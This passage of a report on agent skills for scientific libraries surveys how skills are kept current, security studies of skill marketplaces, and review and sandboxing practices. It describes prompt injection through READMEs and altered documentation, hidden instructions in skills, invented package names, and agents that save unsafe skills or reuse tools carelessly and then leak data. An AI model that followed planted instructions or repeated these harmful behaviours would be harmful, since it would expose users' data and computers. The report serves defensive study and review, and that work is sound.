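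The tests to rerun should include reference values, since a renamed function or a wrong import usually stops the program anyway. If a test fails, the release's changelog can help find the cause. But agents in *Repo2Skill-Evo* missed outdated lines even when given the complete code changes, and a changelog contains less. Guo and colleagues' findings also suggest that an agent should use the new documentation to change only the lines affected by the release, not rewrite the whole skill. Someone can then easily compare the old and new versions before accepting the change.

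It is often better to retire a skill that nobody can check. In the *Repo2Skill-Evo* trial on ten repositories, GPT-5.4 scored 8.68 out of 10 with the skills alone and 8.64 with the source code alone, but it used about 52,000 tokens per task with the skills and about 273,000 with the source code. An agent without a skill may therefore work just as well, though more slowly, and it reads the version of the library that is installed.

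### Skills inside the package

Library authors can avoid much of this by shipping a skill with the code. tiangolo's *Library Agent Skills* proposes a standard folder for it, `.agents/skills/`, inside the installed package. FastAPI's skill, for example, is in `fastapi/.agents/skills/fastapi/SKILL.md`. An agent can search the installed libraries for such folders and offer the skills to the user. When the user upgrades or downgrades the library, the matching skill is installed with it.

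A shared version number doesn't guarantee a correct skill. If the maintainers of labstats changed the default and forgot to update the skill, they would ship the mistake to everyone. But they know about the change before anyone else, and they can add the skill's tests to the checks they already run before a release.

*Writing Agent Skills for an Open Source Project* (Saucer, 2026) describes how the Apache DataFusion team created a skill for the Python version of its open-source system for querying data. An agent drafted the text, but the maintainers told it which four parts of the library users need most and gave it the hand-written user guide. They advise against using automatically generated reference pages at this stage, because those pages cover everything without indicating which parts matter most. An agent that writes a skill from a Sphinx site should therefore start with the tutorials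 and use the reference pages to check details.

Most of the work came after the draft, when the maintainers watched agents use the skill and added a rule for each mistake. One rule is to combine conditions with `&` instead of Python's `and`, which runs but doesn't combine them as intended.

They then tested the skill on TPC-H, a standard set of 22 database questions with published answers. The agent started each round in a new session without access to existing solutions. The team looked especially at its first attempt, before it could correct itself. They continued until all 22 answers were right, then reviewed every program by hand. This is a demanding reference-value test. But the team improved the skill on the same questions, and Saucer reports no comparison with agents without the skill, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

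The finished skill has 722 lines. To keep it current, the maintainers wrote a second skill that compares the first with the library after each major update and lists what is out of date. Such audits also need checking, because when a similar skill first searched for missing functions, it led to twelve reports, several of them partly wrong.

DataFusion keeps its skill in the project's repository, and users install it with a separate command, so a user with an older version of the library could install a skill that describes a newer version. Placing the skill inside the package would prevent this mismatch.

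### The cost for small scientific projects

DataFusion had several contributors and an existing benchmark of questions with answers. A scientific library may have no benchmark and only one maintainer, often a researcher with other duties. Writing 722 lines and auditing them after every release would be a lot of work for that person.

A much smaller skill could still be worthwhile. The maintainer knows which mistakes users make and may need only an afternoon to write a page listing them. The page can omit whatever a model already writes correctly unaided, which also leaves less text to go out of date. For tests, Saucer suggests using the project's existing examples. The maintainer describes in plain words what each example does and checks whether a new agent can reproduce it with only the skill and the documentation. In science, the example should also have a known numerical result, which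 the library's own tests may already contain.

The work then recurs with each release, but many small libraries change slowly. A library that has not changed for years needs few updates to its skill, although its dependencies may still change. If the maintainer has no time to write even a short skill, adding a clear warning and a second worked example to the documentation would help both human readers and agents that write their own skills.

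## Security surveys, experiments and incidents

A skill can give the right answer and still put a researcher's data at risk. Suppose an agent writes a labstats skill that also uploads the results to a shared folder. The script might carelessly print the folder's password along with the result, which would put the password in the agent's conversation. The agent might also copy the upload step from an online tutorial that an attacker had altered to send a second copy of the results elsewhere. Or the script might need a package to read files from the laboratory's scales, and the model might make up a plausible name for one. Anyone could then register that name on PyPI, and the script might later install a stranger's code.

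*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a classification of threats, also separates malicious scripts, hostile outside content, and dependencies that an attacker later replaces. A figure for one of these threats is weak evidence about the others.

Most figures on skill security come from scans of public marketplaces. These scans cover published skills, mostly of unknown authorship, not skills that an agent wrote for itself and keeps in a private folder. The figures on malicious skills are a poor guide to a skill written by a researcher's own agent, because people who want to spread malware have a reason to publish skills. The figures on careless mistakes are more relevant, because an agent can make the same mistakes.

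### A scan of 31,132 published skills

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one. The system found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of 31,132 skills, or 26.1%.

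The researchers used the word "vulnerability" broadly, as the breakdown by severity shows:

| Most serious problem in the skill | Share of all skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, disguised code, collecting passwords |
| Medium | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address, using administrator rights |
| Low | 12.8% | No fixed versions for required packages, excessive permissions |

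Almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, which usually result from poor habits. The researchers regard the high-severity patterns as signs of probable malice. But when they reviewed the 87 most suspicious skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23.

The system flagged 40.6% of the skills that bundle scripts and 24.2% of those that contain only instructions, so the share was about 1.7 times as high with scripts. The odds of a vulnerability, meaning the share flagged divided by the share not flagged, were 2.12 times as high. Skills for scientific libraries usually include scripts and so belong to the riskier group, although a script also gives a scanner more text to flag.

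To measure the system's errors, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The system flagged 60 skills, including 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones, for a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. The other 8 skills it flagged were among the 137 judged sound, a false-alarm rate of 5.8%.

These rates make it possible to correct the headline figure. If p is the true share of vulnerable skills, the system should flag this share:

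```
flagged = recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)
  0.261 = 0.825 × p + 0.058 × (1 − p)
      p = (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058) = 0.265
```

The corrected figure, 26.5%, is almost the same because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Across the whole collection, the system would have missed about 1,400 vulnerable skills and flagged about 1,300 that had no vulnerability. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%, since the hand-labelled sample was small and the model's classifications varied between runs.

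The errors matter more to someone deciding about a single skill. Roughly one flag in six is a false alarm, and about one in six vulnerable skills goes undetected.

The correction also keeps the broad definition. The people who labelled the 200 skills used the same list of patterns as the system, so the comparison measures how well the two agree on which skills match the list, not how many skills could cause harm. In a small trial, the researchers ran 25 skills that the system had flagged with high confidence, and 72% behaved in a way an attacker could exploit.

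### Why marketplaces report from 6% to 46.8%

In March 2026, marketplaces' own scans marked 6% of skills on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub as suspicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) investigated these differences in *Context Matters*, using 238,180 different skills collected from these sites and GitHub.

The marketplaces differ in content. About 44% of ClawHub's skills include a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. But scanners also disagree about the same skills. Five scanners examined 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and at least one flagged 8,402. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner, and all five flagged only 33. A marketplace can therefore report a high or low figure for flagged skills depending on which scanner it uses.

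Most scanners examine a skill in isolation. A skill that reads server passwords may look alarming but make sense inside a project for managing servers. The researchers therefore selected skills that two scanners had both rated as serious risks, drew a random sample, and had a language model compare each one with parts of the surrounding repository's code and README. Of 2,887 combinations of skill and repository, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

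The 0.52% is a share of the skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flagged share, because its skills have no GitHub repository for comparison. The comparison is designed to detect malicious skills, so it can miss careless ones, such as a skill with a script that fits its project but prints a password.

Two reviewers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. By the formula for a run of passing tests, this result is still compatible with up to 15% of such repositories being malicious. The study gives good reason to distrust a raw count of flags, but it cannot establish how rare malicious skills are.

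### Malicious skills and merely vulnerable ones

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 skills for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk, and found a critical problem in 534, or 13.4%. They confirmed by hand that 76 skills, about 1.9%, were malicious, and counted these separately from weaknesses that somebody else could exploit.

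The lower figure is a minimum because the team did not have time to review every flagged skill. It also counts copies, so a few attackers can raise the total considerably. One party had used a program to produce more than 40 skills on the same pattern.

Many other skills had no harmful purpose but could help an attacker. On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills fetched material that outsiders control, such as web pages or forum posts, and an agent may follow instructions planted there. Among the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, none had a critical problem, but 9% fetched outside material.

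A skill that an agent writes to look up the latest documentation is vulnerable in this way. It may work as intended for months, but its safety depends on everyone who can edit the pages it reads.

### Careless code, checked by hand

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, set malware aside and looked for unintended flaws. They scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and reviewed by hand every case that their main detectors flagged. The number of real problems was much smaller than the number of flags:

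| Possible flaw | Skills flagged | Skills confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the agent can make the script run other commands | 848 | 315 |
| Input from the agent can reach a known flaw in a required package | 1,419 | 47 |
| The script prints a password or other secret | 433 | 22 |

The 315 skills in the first row make up 0.6% of the marketplace, or 1.5% of the skills that contain code. These percentages are far below 26.1%, mainly because the researchers counted only specific flaws and confirmed each one. Both percentages are minimums because the detectors missed some cases. For printed secrets, a further sample suggested about 125 more leaks.

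One of the confirmed skills helps people read e-books. It sends excerpts to a language model, which writes a short program to find the chapters, and the skill runs this program without checking it. The text of a book can therefore influence what code runs on the reader's computer. A skill that immediately runs code a model has written from documentation has the same weakness.

Li and colleagues tested whether such flaws matter in practice, using harmless test code in a sandbox. They exploited 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own scripts when they supplied the input directly. They then planted instructions in outside content and gave it to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The agent ran the test code with 48.5% of 200 flagged skills, but the code reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases, the agent's own command line ran the code before the skill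 started, so a flawless skill would not have prevented it.

Outdated packages were far more common than exploitable ones. Of the skills whose package versions the researchers could determine, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known security flaw. In 78.3% of those skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the affected package in only 1.7% of cases, even though more than half of these skills had received some update.

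Liu and colleagues count a missing version number as a vulnerability, because a later release could contain malicious code. But following the advice to tie a skill to one library version can preserve a known flaw for years. A laboratory that keeps labstats 1.4.2 to avoid version drift therefore has to watch for security notices about that release.

### Agents that reuse their own tools

None of the marketplace surveys separates skills written by models from those written by people. Experiments are closer to the case of an agent that saves its own code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean unintended harm that arises as an agent improves itself. One of its tests examined tools that agents create and later reuse.

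The test had 25 cases, each based on a different security weakness. In each case, the agent first received an ordinary task that might lead it to write and save a tool, such as unpacking an archive into a given folder. It then received a similar task where a careless tool could do damage, for example because the archive contained a file with a path that led outside the folder. Another model judged whether the agent's behaviour in the second task was unsafe.

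Across eight models, the average unsafe rate was 65.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate at 56% (14 of 25 cases), and GPT-4o had the highest at 76% (19 cases). In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new task required.

The second group matters for anyone who reviews only the saved file. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The tool worked as designed, but the second task needed stricter privacy. If the skill's description named the kinds of data the skill covers, the agent would at least have a reason to stop.

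The researchers chose tasks that would expose weaknesses, so the 65.5% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary tools are unsafe. They did not compare these results with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, so the experiment does not measure how much of the danger comes from reuse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may write safer code. The failures arose without any malicious request in the first task, so the test is still relevant to a researcher working alone.

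### Unsafe procedures that survive as skills

In a later experiment, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a saved skill alone can carry harm from one session to another. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody asks for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project. The agent loads the skill and sends the files again, although the new request was harmless.

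The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks alternated between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, and the agent could update its skills after every three tasks. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session, where the agent kept its skills but not its earlier files or conversations. The researchers tested 21 combinations of harness and skill-writing method across four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

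All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 loaded one and 15 caused harm. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the final tasks, and the worst combination did so in 30.7%. Without saved skills, the rate was close to zero. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agents also completed more of the final tasks than without skills, so a user might see an improvement and have no reason to suspect a problem.

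Mao and colleagues found that average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5% when they replaced malicious tasks with harmless ones. Most researchers will not give their own agents malicious tasks, so this is the most relevant comparison. However, a separate test of two combinations found 16% harm without malicious tasks, so harm may vary widely between agents despite the low average. All the runs used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7.

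The danger is greater when outsiders can influence what an agent learns. In tests reported in *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), hostile users got a self-improving agent to save harmful skills in 43.5% to 54.6% of cases, with up to four attempts each. A shared laboratory agent that turns everyone's requests into skills would be more exposed than one that writes a skill from a manual and then stops.

### Tampered documentation and source code

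An agent that works only from documentation has to trust it. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) added altered pages to a collection of genuine documentation that models searched while writing code, then measured how often the models recommended a package chosen by the attacker. They tested Python, Rust and JavaScript, with models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

The attack succeeded more than half the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw graphs. It sometimes worked when only one page in 10,000 was altered. A large collection of genuine pages is not enough protection, because the search may rank an altered page first.

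Success in this experiment meant that the model recommended the package, which could cause harm only if somebody then installed it. An agent may take that step without a human decision. CASCADE's Code Agent, for example, installs missing packages by itself.

The risk also depends on which sources the agent reads. An attacker normally needs access to a library's project or hosting to alter its official Sphinx site, but adding a page to the open web is much easier. Systems that search widely, such as CASCADE and SkillFoundry, find examples and corrections that the official manual lacks, but they also rely on more unknown authors and are more likely to read a tampered source.

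*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) gives some evidence of how often such text occurs outside experiments. It reports a search of two million README files on GitHub, the introductory pages that docs-ingestor and Skilldo both read. About 5.1% contained text that is hidden when the page is displayed. A model judged that hidden passages in 1,864 repositories, fewer than one in a thousand, could steer an AI agent. That count includes passages not meant to cause harm.

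Readers can also miss instructions that are in plain view. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports a user study in which 15 people reviewed README files containing planted instructions, and none marked the instructions as suspicious in any of 45 reviews. The researchers had asked them to improve the clarity of the files, not to look for security problems. People might notice more if they knew what to look for, but someone who skims a manual to see whether a skill matches it is probably closer to the position of these participants.

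Agents did little better with tampered code. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by inserting malicious code into copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The six models tested refused between 1 and 27 of the samples (0.27% to 7.28%). When the researchers retested two of the models with an explicit instruction to check for safety, refusals rose to about 69%. Agents that read a library's source code to fill gaps in the manual therefore cannot be relied on to notice tampering.

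### Invented packages

A model can also introduce a danger absent from its sources by naming a package that does not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models do this. Each model answered almost 40,000 programming questions in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the package names in the answers against PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, and counted a name as invented if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

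| Model | Invented share of all package mentions (%) | Python only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 |

An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found average rates of invented packages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, does about as well as the commercial ones, but the best rate has barely changed. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted some correct import statements as invented packages. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it.

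All five models invented 104 names in common. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. So far, few people seem to register invented names. Of 2,282 names, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers or to people who chose the name for unrelated reasons. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the indexes removed it.

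Churilov tested only models that answered without looking anything up. Agents that search documentation might avoid most of these errors. A manual normally gives the install command for its own library, so an agent that writes a skill for labstats is unlikely to invent a wrong name for that package. It is more likely to invent the name of a helper package that the manual never mentions, such as one for reading an unusual file format.

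Running the code in a clean environment catches an invented package name only if nobody has registered that name, because the installation then fails and the agent has to find another package. If somebody has registered it, the installation succeeds and the test may pass, but that person's code has already run on the computer.

A saved skill gives an attacker more time to register a package name that it mentions. Among the names that Churilov had not published, the median time until somebody registered one was 89 days. If a skill's instructions mention an optional package that the agent never tried to install, the install command might fail harmlessly in May and install a stranger's package in August, with no change to the skill.

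### Documented incidents

Malicious skills are already a problem on public marketplaces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 cases, eight of which were still available for download when they published their report. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, describes a harmless demonstration from June 2026 in which a security firm showed that the approval of a published skill did not cover content that changed later.

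A change of ownership can create a similar gap. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace entries pointed to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and told the marketplaces. They did not report that anyone had exploited the gap.

None of these surveys, experiments and reports documents real harm from a skill that an agent wrote for itself. Shao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues describe unsafe tools and skills, but these caused harm only in test environments. The lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety, because self-written skills are recent and most sit in private folders that no marketplace scans. If one of them leaked a password, the account's owner might notice only the later misuse and never connect it with the skill.

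## How people review and restrict generated skills

Checking a self-written skill falls to the people who use it. A good early model for this is Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, who built an agent for questions about drug treatment. It draws on 211 tools, most of which look something up in a source such as the official labels of US drugs. A system called ToolGen made the tools from API documentation in four steps:

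1. One agent summarises what the API can do.
2. A second agent writes a specification for each tool, with its arguments and a rule for turning a call into a request.
3. A third agent makes up test cases and checks that the tool works.
4. Experts review each tool by hand and refine it.

The experts checked that the tools were correct, handled unexpected inputs and had a meaningful use. An automated test can partly cover the first two, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether a working query answers a question a doctor would ask. Gao and colleagues varied the number of tools and the reasoning process in their experiments but kept the expert review, so TxAgent's high scores don't show how much the experts contributed.

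A reviewer usually has more to check in a skill for a scientific library than in a lookup tool, because the skill calculates something new, while the lookup tool returns a fact that somebody else has already checked.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer of the labstats skill needs three kinds of knowledge. A programmer can see that the script calls spread(values) without choosing a divisor. Someone who knows the library can add that version 1.4.2 divides by the number of values in that case. Only someone who knows statistics and what the researcher weighed can see that this divisor doesn't suit the question. Any one of these people, reviewing alone, might approve the skill, so a small laboratory may need two people to review each skill together.

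Different models can lack the same knowledge. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one mistake in each of several short Python functions and had models review each function five times. Claude found all five textbook programming errors every time, but never flagged that a function for estimating interest rates used a method that breaks bond-market convention. In a further test, four models all missed a violation of a medical coding rule that an external cause, such as an accident, cannot be a patient's main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jets and piston aircraft must carry, and Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped figures were the official rule.

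Zietsman chose these mistakes to be hard to see, so the results don't measure how often models miss errors in ordinary code. At first, comments stating the right conventions accidentally let the model find mistakes by comparing them with the code, and Zietsman had to remove those comments to make the test fair. Skill authors can give reviewers a similar chance to catch mistakes by stating a skill's divisor and the reason for it.

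### How people review AI-written code

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), which draws on a survey of scientists who program, reports that verification of generated code is rarely standardised. The paper also reports that the decision to accept such code may depend only on one person's exchanges with an AI tool.

Most measurements come from software projects, where a developer proposes a change in a "pull request" and others can review it before the project accepts, or "merges", it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

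That looks like neglect, but human-written code often gets little review too. This table covers only projects that had both kinds of pull request:

| Recorded review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% to 31% of all pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. About 26% of the human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on human-written code. These records may undercount review, because a person can read code without leaving a comment, or overstate it, because a comment such as "looks good" counts as a review.

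*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9% of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had not changed since the agent submitted them. This could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it closely.

People seem to spend longer on code they believe a model wrote. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some sections were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at those sections for up to 60% longer. Their eye movements were no more detailed, which suggests they did not read more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped.

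A good explanation can also influence a reviewer. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. Besides correctness, participants favoured fixes that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw, kept the original functions and looked easy to install. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Some participants switched to that fix, but most ignored the information. The experiment measured preferences rather than the ability to find faults, but it gives some reason to fear that reviewers will approve a generated skill too easily if its instructions are clear and confident.

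### Models as reviewers

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) has better figures on the faults that models miss. Yang, He and colleagues traced 1,000 known bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then asked agents to review those pull requests without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

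Half of the bugs were discovered only after developers merged the change, and the best agent found 64.2% of that half. A model can therefore catch many faults that the original developers missed, which is a good reason to use one even when a person also reviews the skill.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from one large company's private code, partly because more of these bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also sometimes believed misleading comments or misjudged how an outside library behaves. These weaknesses matter for a skill about an obscure library, so the reviewing agent should have the library installed and the documentation at hand. The user should also tell it to run the script, because even the best agent ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. In the study, prompts that encouraged more exploration improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised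 the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

The benchmark counts the bugs that agents find but not their false alarms, which take up a human reviewer's time. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that projects closed without merging. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the AI's feedback was useful. AI reviews can also draw attention to the wrong places. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers with AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. It may be better for a person to read a skill before the model's comments.

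### Flaws visible in SKILL.md

Some problems are visible without running anything. In July 2026, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, examined 238 SKILL.md files from popular repositories. They collected advice from 29 online guides and turned it into a list of 26 flaws, one for each piece of advice that an author might ignore. A file had 10.5 of these flaws on average, and only one file had none. These are some of the most common:

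| Flaw | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Nothing discourages the agent from skipping required steps | 94% |
| Important warnings don't stand out | 81% |
| The agent has no way to ask a person for feedback | 77% |
| Common pitfalls and their solutions are missing | 71% |
| There is no step for checking the result | 69% |
| Nothing stops the agent from trying unsuitable tasks | 67% |
| The file prescribes an exact series of commands | 62% |

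A language model identified most of the flaws. On 53 files that people had also labelled, its precision was 0.79 and its recall was 0.78, which is accurate enough to estimate overall shares but not to judge a single file.

Hong and colleagues did not test whether the flaws make agents' results worse, and some of the advice may not suit science. For example, the last item in the table is a flaw only if an agent should be free to adapt its steps. A scientist who needs the same analysis every time may want to keep those steps the same.

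A reader can see within a minute that the labstats SKILL.md has no check on the final number and no warning about the divisor. Adding both would remove two flaws from the list, but the file could still be wrong, because a sentence recommending the wrong divisor would also count as a warning.

The researchers also followed 142 of the files through later edits. The flaws seldom disappeared, so the best time to fix them is before anyone starts using the skill.

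### What OWASP and Anthropic advise

In June 2026, OWASP, a software security nonprofit, published version 0.5 of its *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a list of skill risks. The list rates malicious skills and supply chain attacks as critical. It rates excessive permissions, misleading descriptions, unsafe loading of files and weak isolation as high, and uncontrolled updates, poor scanning, lack of oversight and careless reuse on other platforms as medium.

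Much of its advice applies to self-written skills too. A skill should list the files, network addresses and commands it needs, and the system should enforce that list while the skill runs. Users should install exact versions and keep an inventory of their skills. They should treat a scanner's approval as advice only, because a skill can contain instructions written in invisible characters.

Anthropic's overview of skills for individual users is less strict about self-written skills. It lists skills "you created yourself" among the trusted sources, but doesn't specify whether that includes a skill that the user's agent wrote and the user never read.

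Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, the guide for organisations, is stricter. It requires a review of any skill from a third party or a colleague, and the author of a skill may not be its reviewer. The reviewer has eight tasks:

1. Read every file in the folder.
2. Run the scripts in a sandbox and compare the results with the skill's description.
3. Look for instructions that tell the agent to ignore safety rules or hide its actions.
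4. Look for network access.
5. Look for passwords written into the files.
6. List the commands and tools that the skill tells the agent to use, and consider what they could do in combination.
7. Check where any web addresses lead.
8. Look for steps that read sensitive data and then send it elsewhere, including in the agent's replies.

Only the second task tests much of a skill's correctness, and the labstats skill would pass it because the script does print a standard deviation. Anthropic covers correctness separately by asking authors for test questions, but only three to five per skill. By the formula for a run of passing tests, five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Some of the questions also have to test whether the agent loads the skill at the right moment, so even fewer test whether its answers are correct.

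It makes sense to treat the researcher who requested a generated skill as its author. That researcher probably shares the agent's assumptions about the task, so someone else should review the skill.

### What a sandbox stops

Suppose a laboratory runs the labstats script in a sandbox that has no network, no passwords and read-only access to a copy of the data:

| What the script tries to do | Result |
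|---|---|
| Delete the raw readings | Blocked |
| Send the readings to an outside address | Blocked |
| Install a stranger's package from the internet | Blocked |
| Print the laboratory's password | Nothing to print |
| Divide by the wrong number | Wrong result, no warning |

The measures in the first four rows are worth the effort because some losses are permanent. K-Dense, a company that publishes scientific skills, gives the example of genetic data from a group of people whose consent took two years to obtain. Restoring a backup also can't undo the theft of data.

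How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. A script that can write to a folder can delete what is there, and a script that can contact one approved address can send data to it. The sandbox also doesn't control the agent's replies, which may contain whatever the script printed.

Users often get less protection than they expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill has no network access on the Claude API, but in Claude Code it has the same network access as any other program on the computer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that Claude Code now offers file and network isolation. But the skill format doesn't require authors to state what access a skill needs, so users may be unable to tell whether the limits are tight enough. The paper also warns that a single approval can give a skill lasting permissions. In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers used this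 to run ransomware through a skill.

No setting prevents the error in the last row of the table, because the script needs only the readings to produce a wrong number. People need other evidence to find such errors. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an evaluation of two automated research systems. Mistakes such as using the same data for training and testing were easy to overlook in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the code and logs to find them. A laboratory should therefore keep the code and logs for any result it may publish.

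### From draft to trusted

A laboratory can combine this guidance with the tests from earlier sections in a procedure with four stages. A skill gains access to more data as people learn more about it:

| Stage | Requirement | Network for scripts | Data and files | Use of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | An agent has written the skill | None | Made-up or public data in a sandbox | None |
| Tested | It has passed execution and reference-value tests since its last edit | None | Copies of non-sensitive data in a sandbox | Exploration only |
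| Reviewed | Someone other than the author has read every file and checked the method | Addresses the reviewer approved | Read-only project data and one output folder | Papers, after a separate check of the main numbers |
| Trusted | It has given correct results in several projects and has a named owner | Addresses the reviewer approved | Sensitive data if the task needs it and the rules allow it | Routine work by the whole group |

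Someone has to install the library in the sandbox beforehand, because a draft's scripts cannot download anything. The agent that writes the draft still needs to read the documentation, but it can do that outside the sandbox.

Drafts should be kept in a separate folder from working skills. Claude Code automatically finds skills in `.claude/skills/`, so a draft saved there is available to the agent in later sessions.

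A skill can also return to a lower level of trust. Anthropic advises organisations to treat every update as a new skill that needs a full security review. It also recommends recording a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, which shows whether the file has changed since the review. A skill should be retested after a new release of the library, even if the skill's own files are the same.

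No study discussed here has tested such a procedure as a whole. The first two stages take little human effort, because an agent can do most of the work once someone has supplied the reference values. The third stage takes an expert's time, and people disagree about when it is worth doing.

### Reviewing every skill or only the risky ones

Reviewing every skill could cancel much of the benefit of having an agent write it. If an expert spent one hour on each of TxAgent's 211 tools, the review would take more than five working weeks. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that developers already worry about the growing gap between the effort of generating code and the effort of reviewing it. Anthropic encourages users to have Claude save successful approaches in a skill as they work, and few people would do that if every skill had to wait for expert review. Reviewers with a long queue may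 start to approve skills without reading them, which is worse than labeling them "unreviewed".

A single unreviewed skill can affect a whole group. Custom skills uploaded to the Claude API are available to everyone in the same workspace, and a request uses the latest version unless it specifies one. One person's upload can therefore immediately change the results colleagues get from their agents, though those colleagues may never have seen the skill.

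In its section on oversight, OWASP recommends approval for every skill an organisation installs. It also proposes, in its section on reuse, labelling each skill with a risk level from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive), so that software can apply the right rules without a separate review of each skill.

A rough calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Let q be the chance that a skill contains a serious mistake, d the chance that a review finds it, n the number of times people would use the skill before noticing the mistake, and h the cost of each wrong result. A review that costs c pays off if:

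```
q × d × n × h > c
```

Suppose q is 10%, d is 50% and a review takes one hour. If the skill draws quick graphs and a bad graph wastes 15 minutes, it takes 80 uses for the review to save an hour on average. If a wrong result leads to 100 hours of work correcting a paper, the review saves more than an hour on average on the first use. The numbers are invented, but the two cases differ so much that better estimates would probably not change the conclusion.

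This favours scaling review to the possible harm, as long as the scale counts wrong results as a harm. OWASP's levels describe damage to computers and data. The labstats skill reads one file and prints one number, so it would get a low level, yet it could put a wrong result in a paper. A laboratory should ask both what a script can access and who will rely on its output. A person should answer these questions, because OWASP warns that a skill's author can understate its risk, and an agent that writes a skill could do so by mistake.

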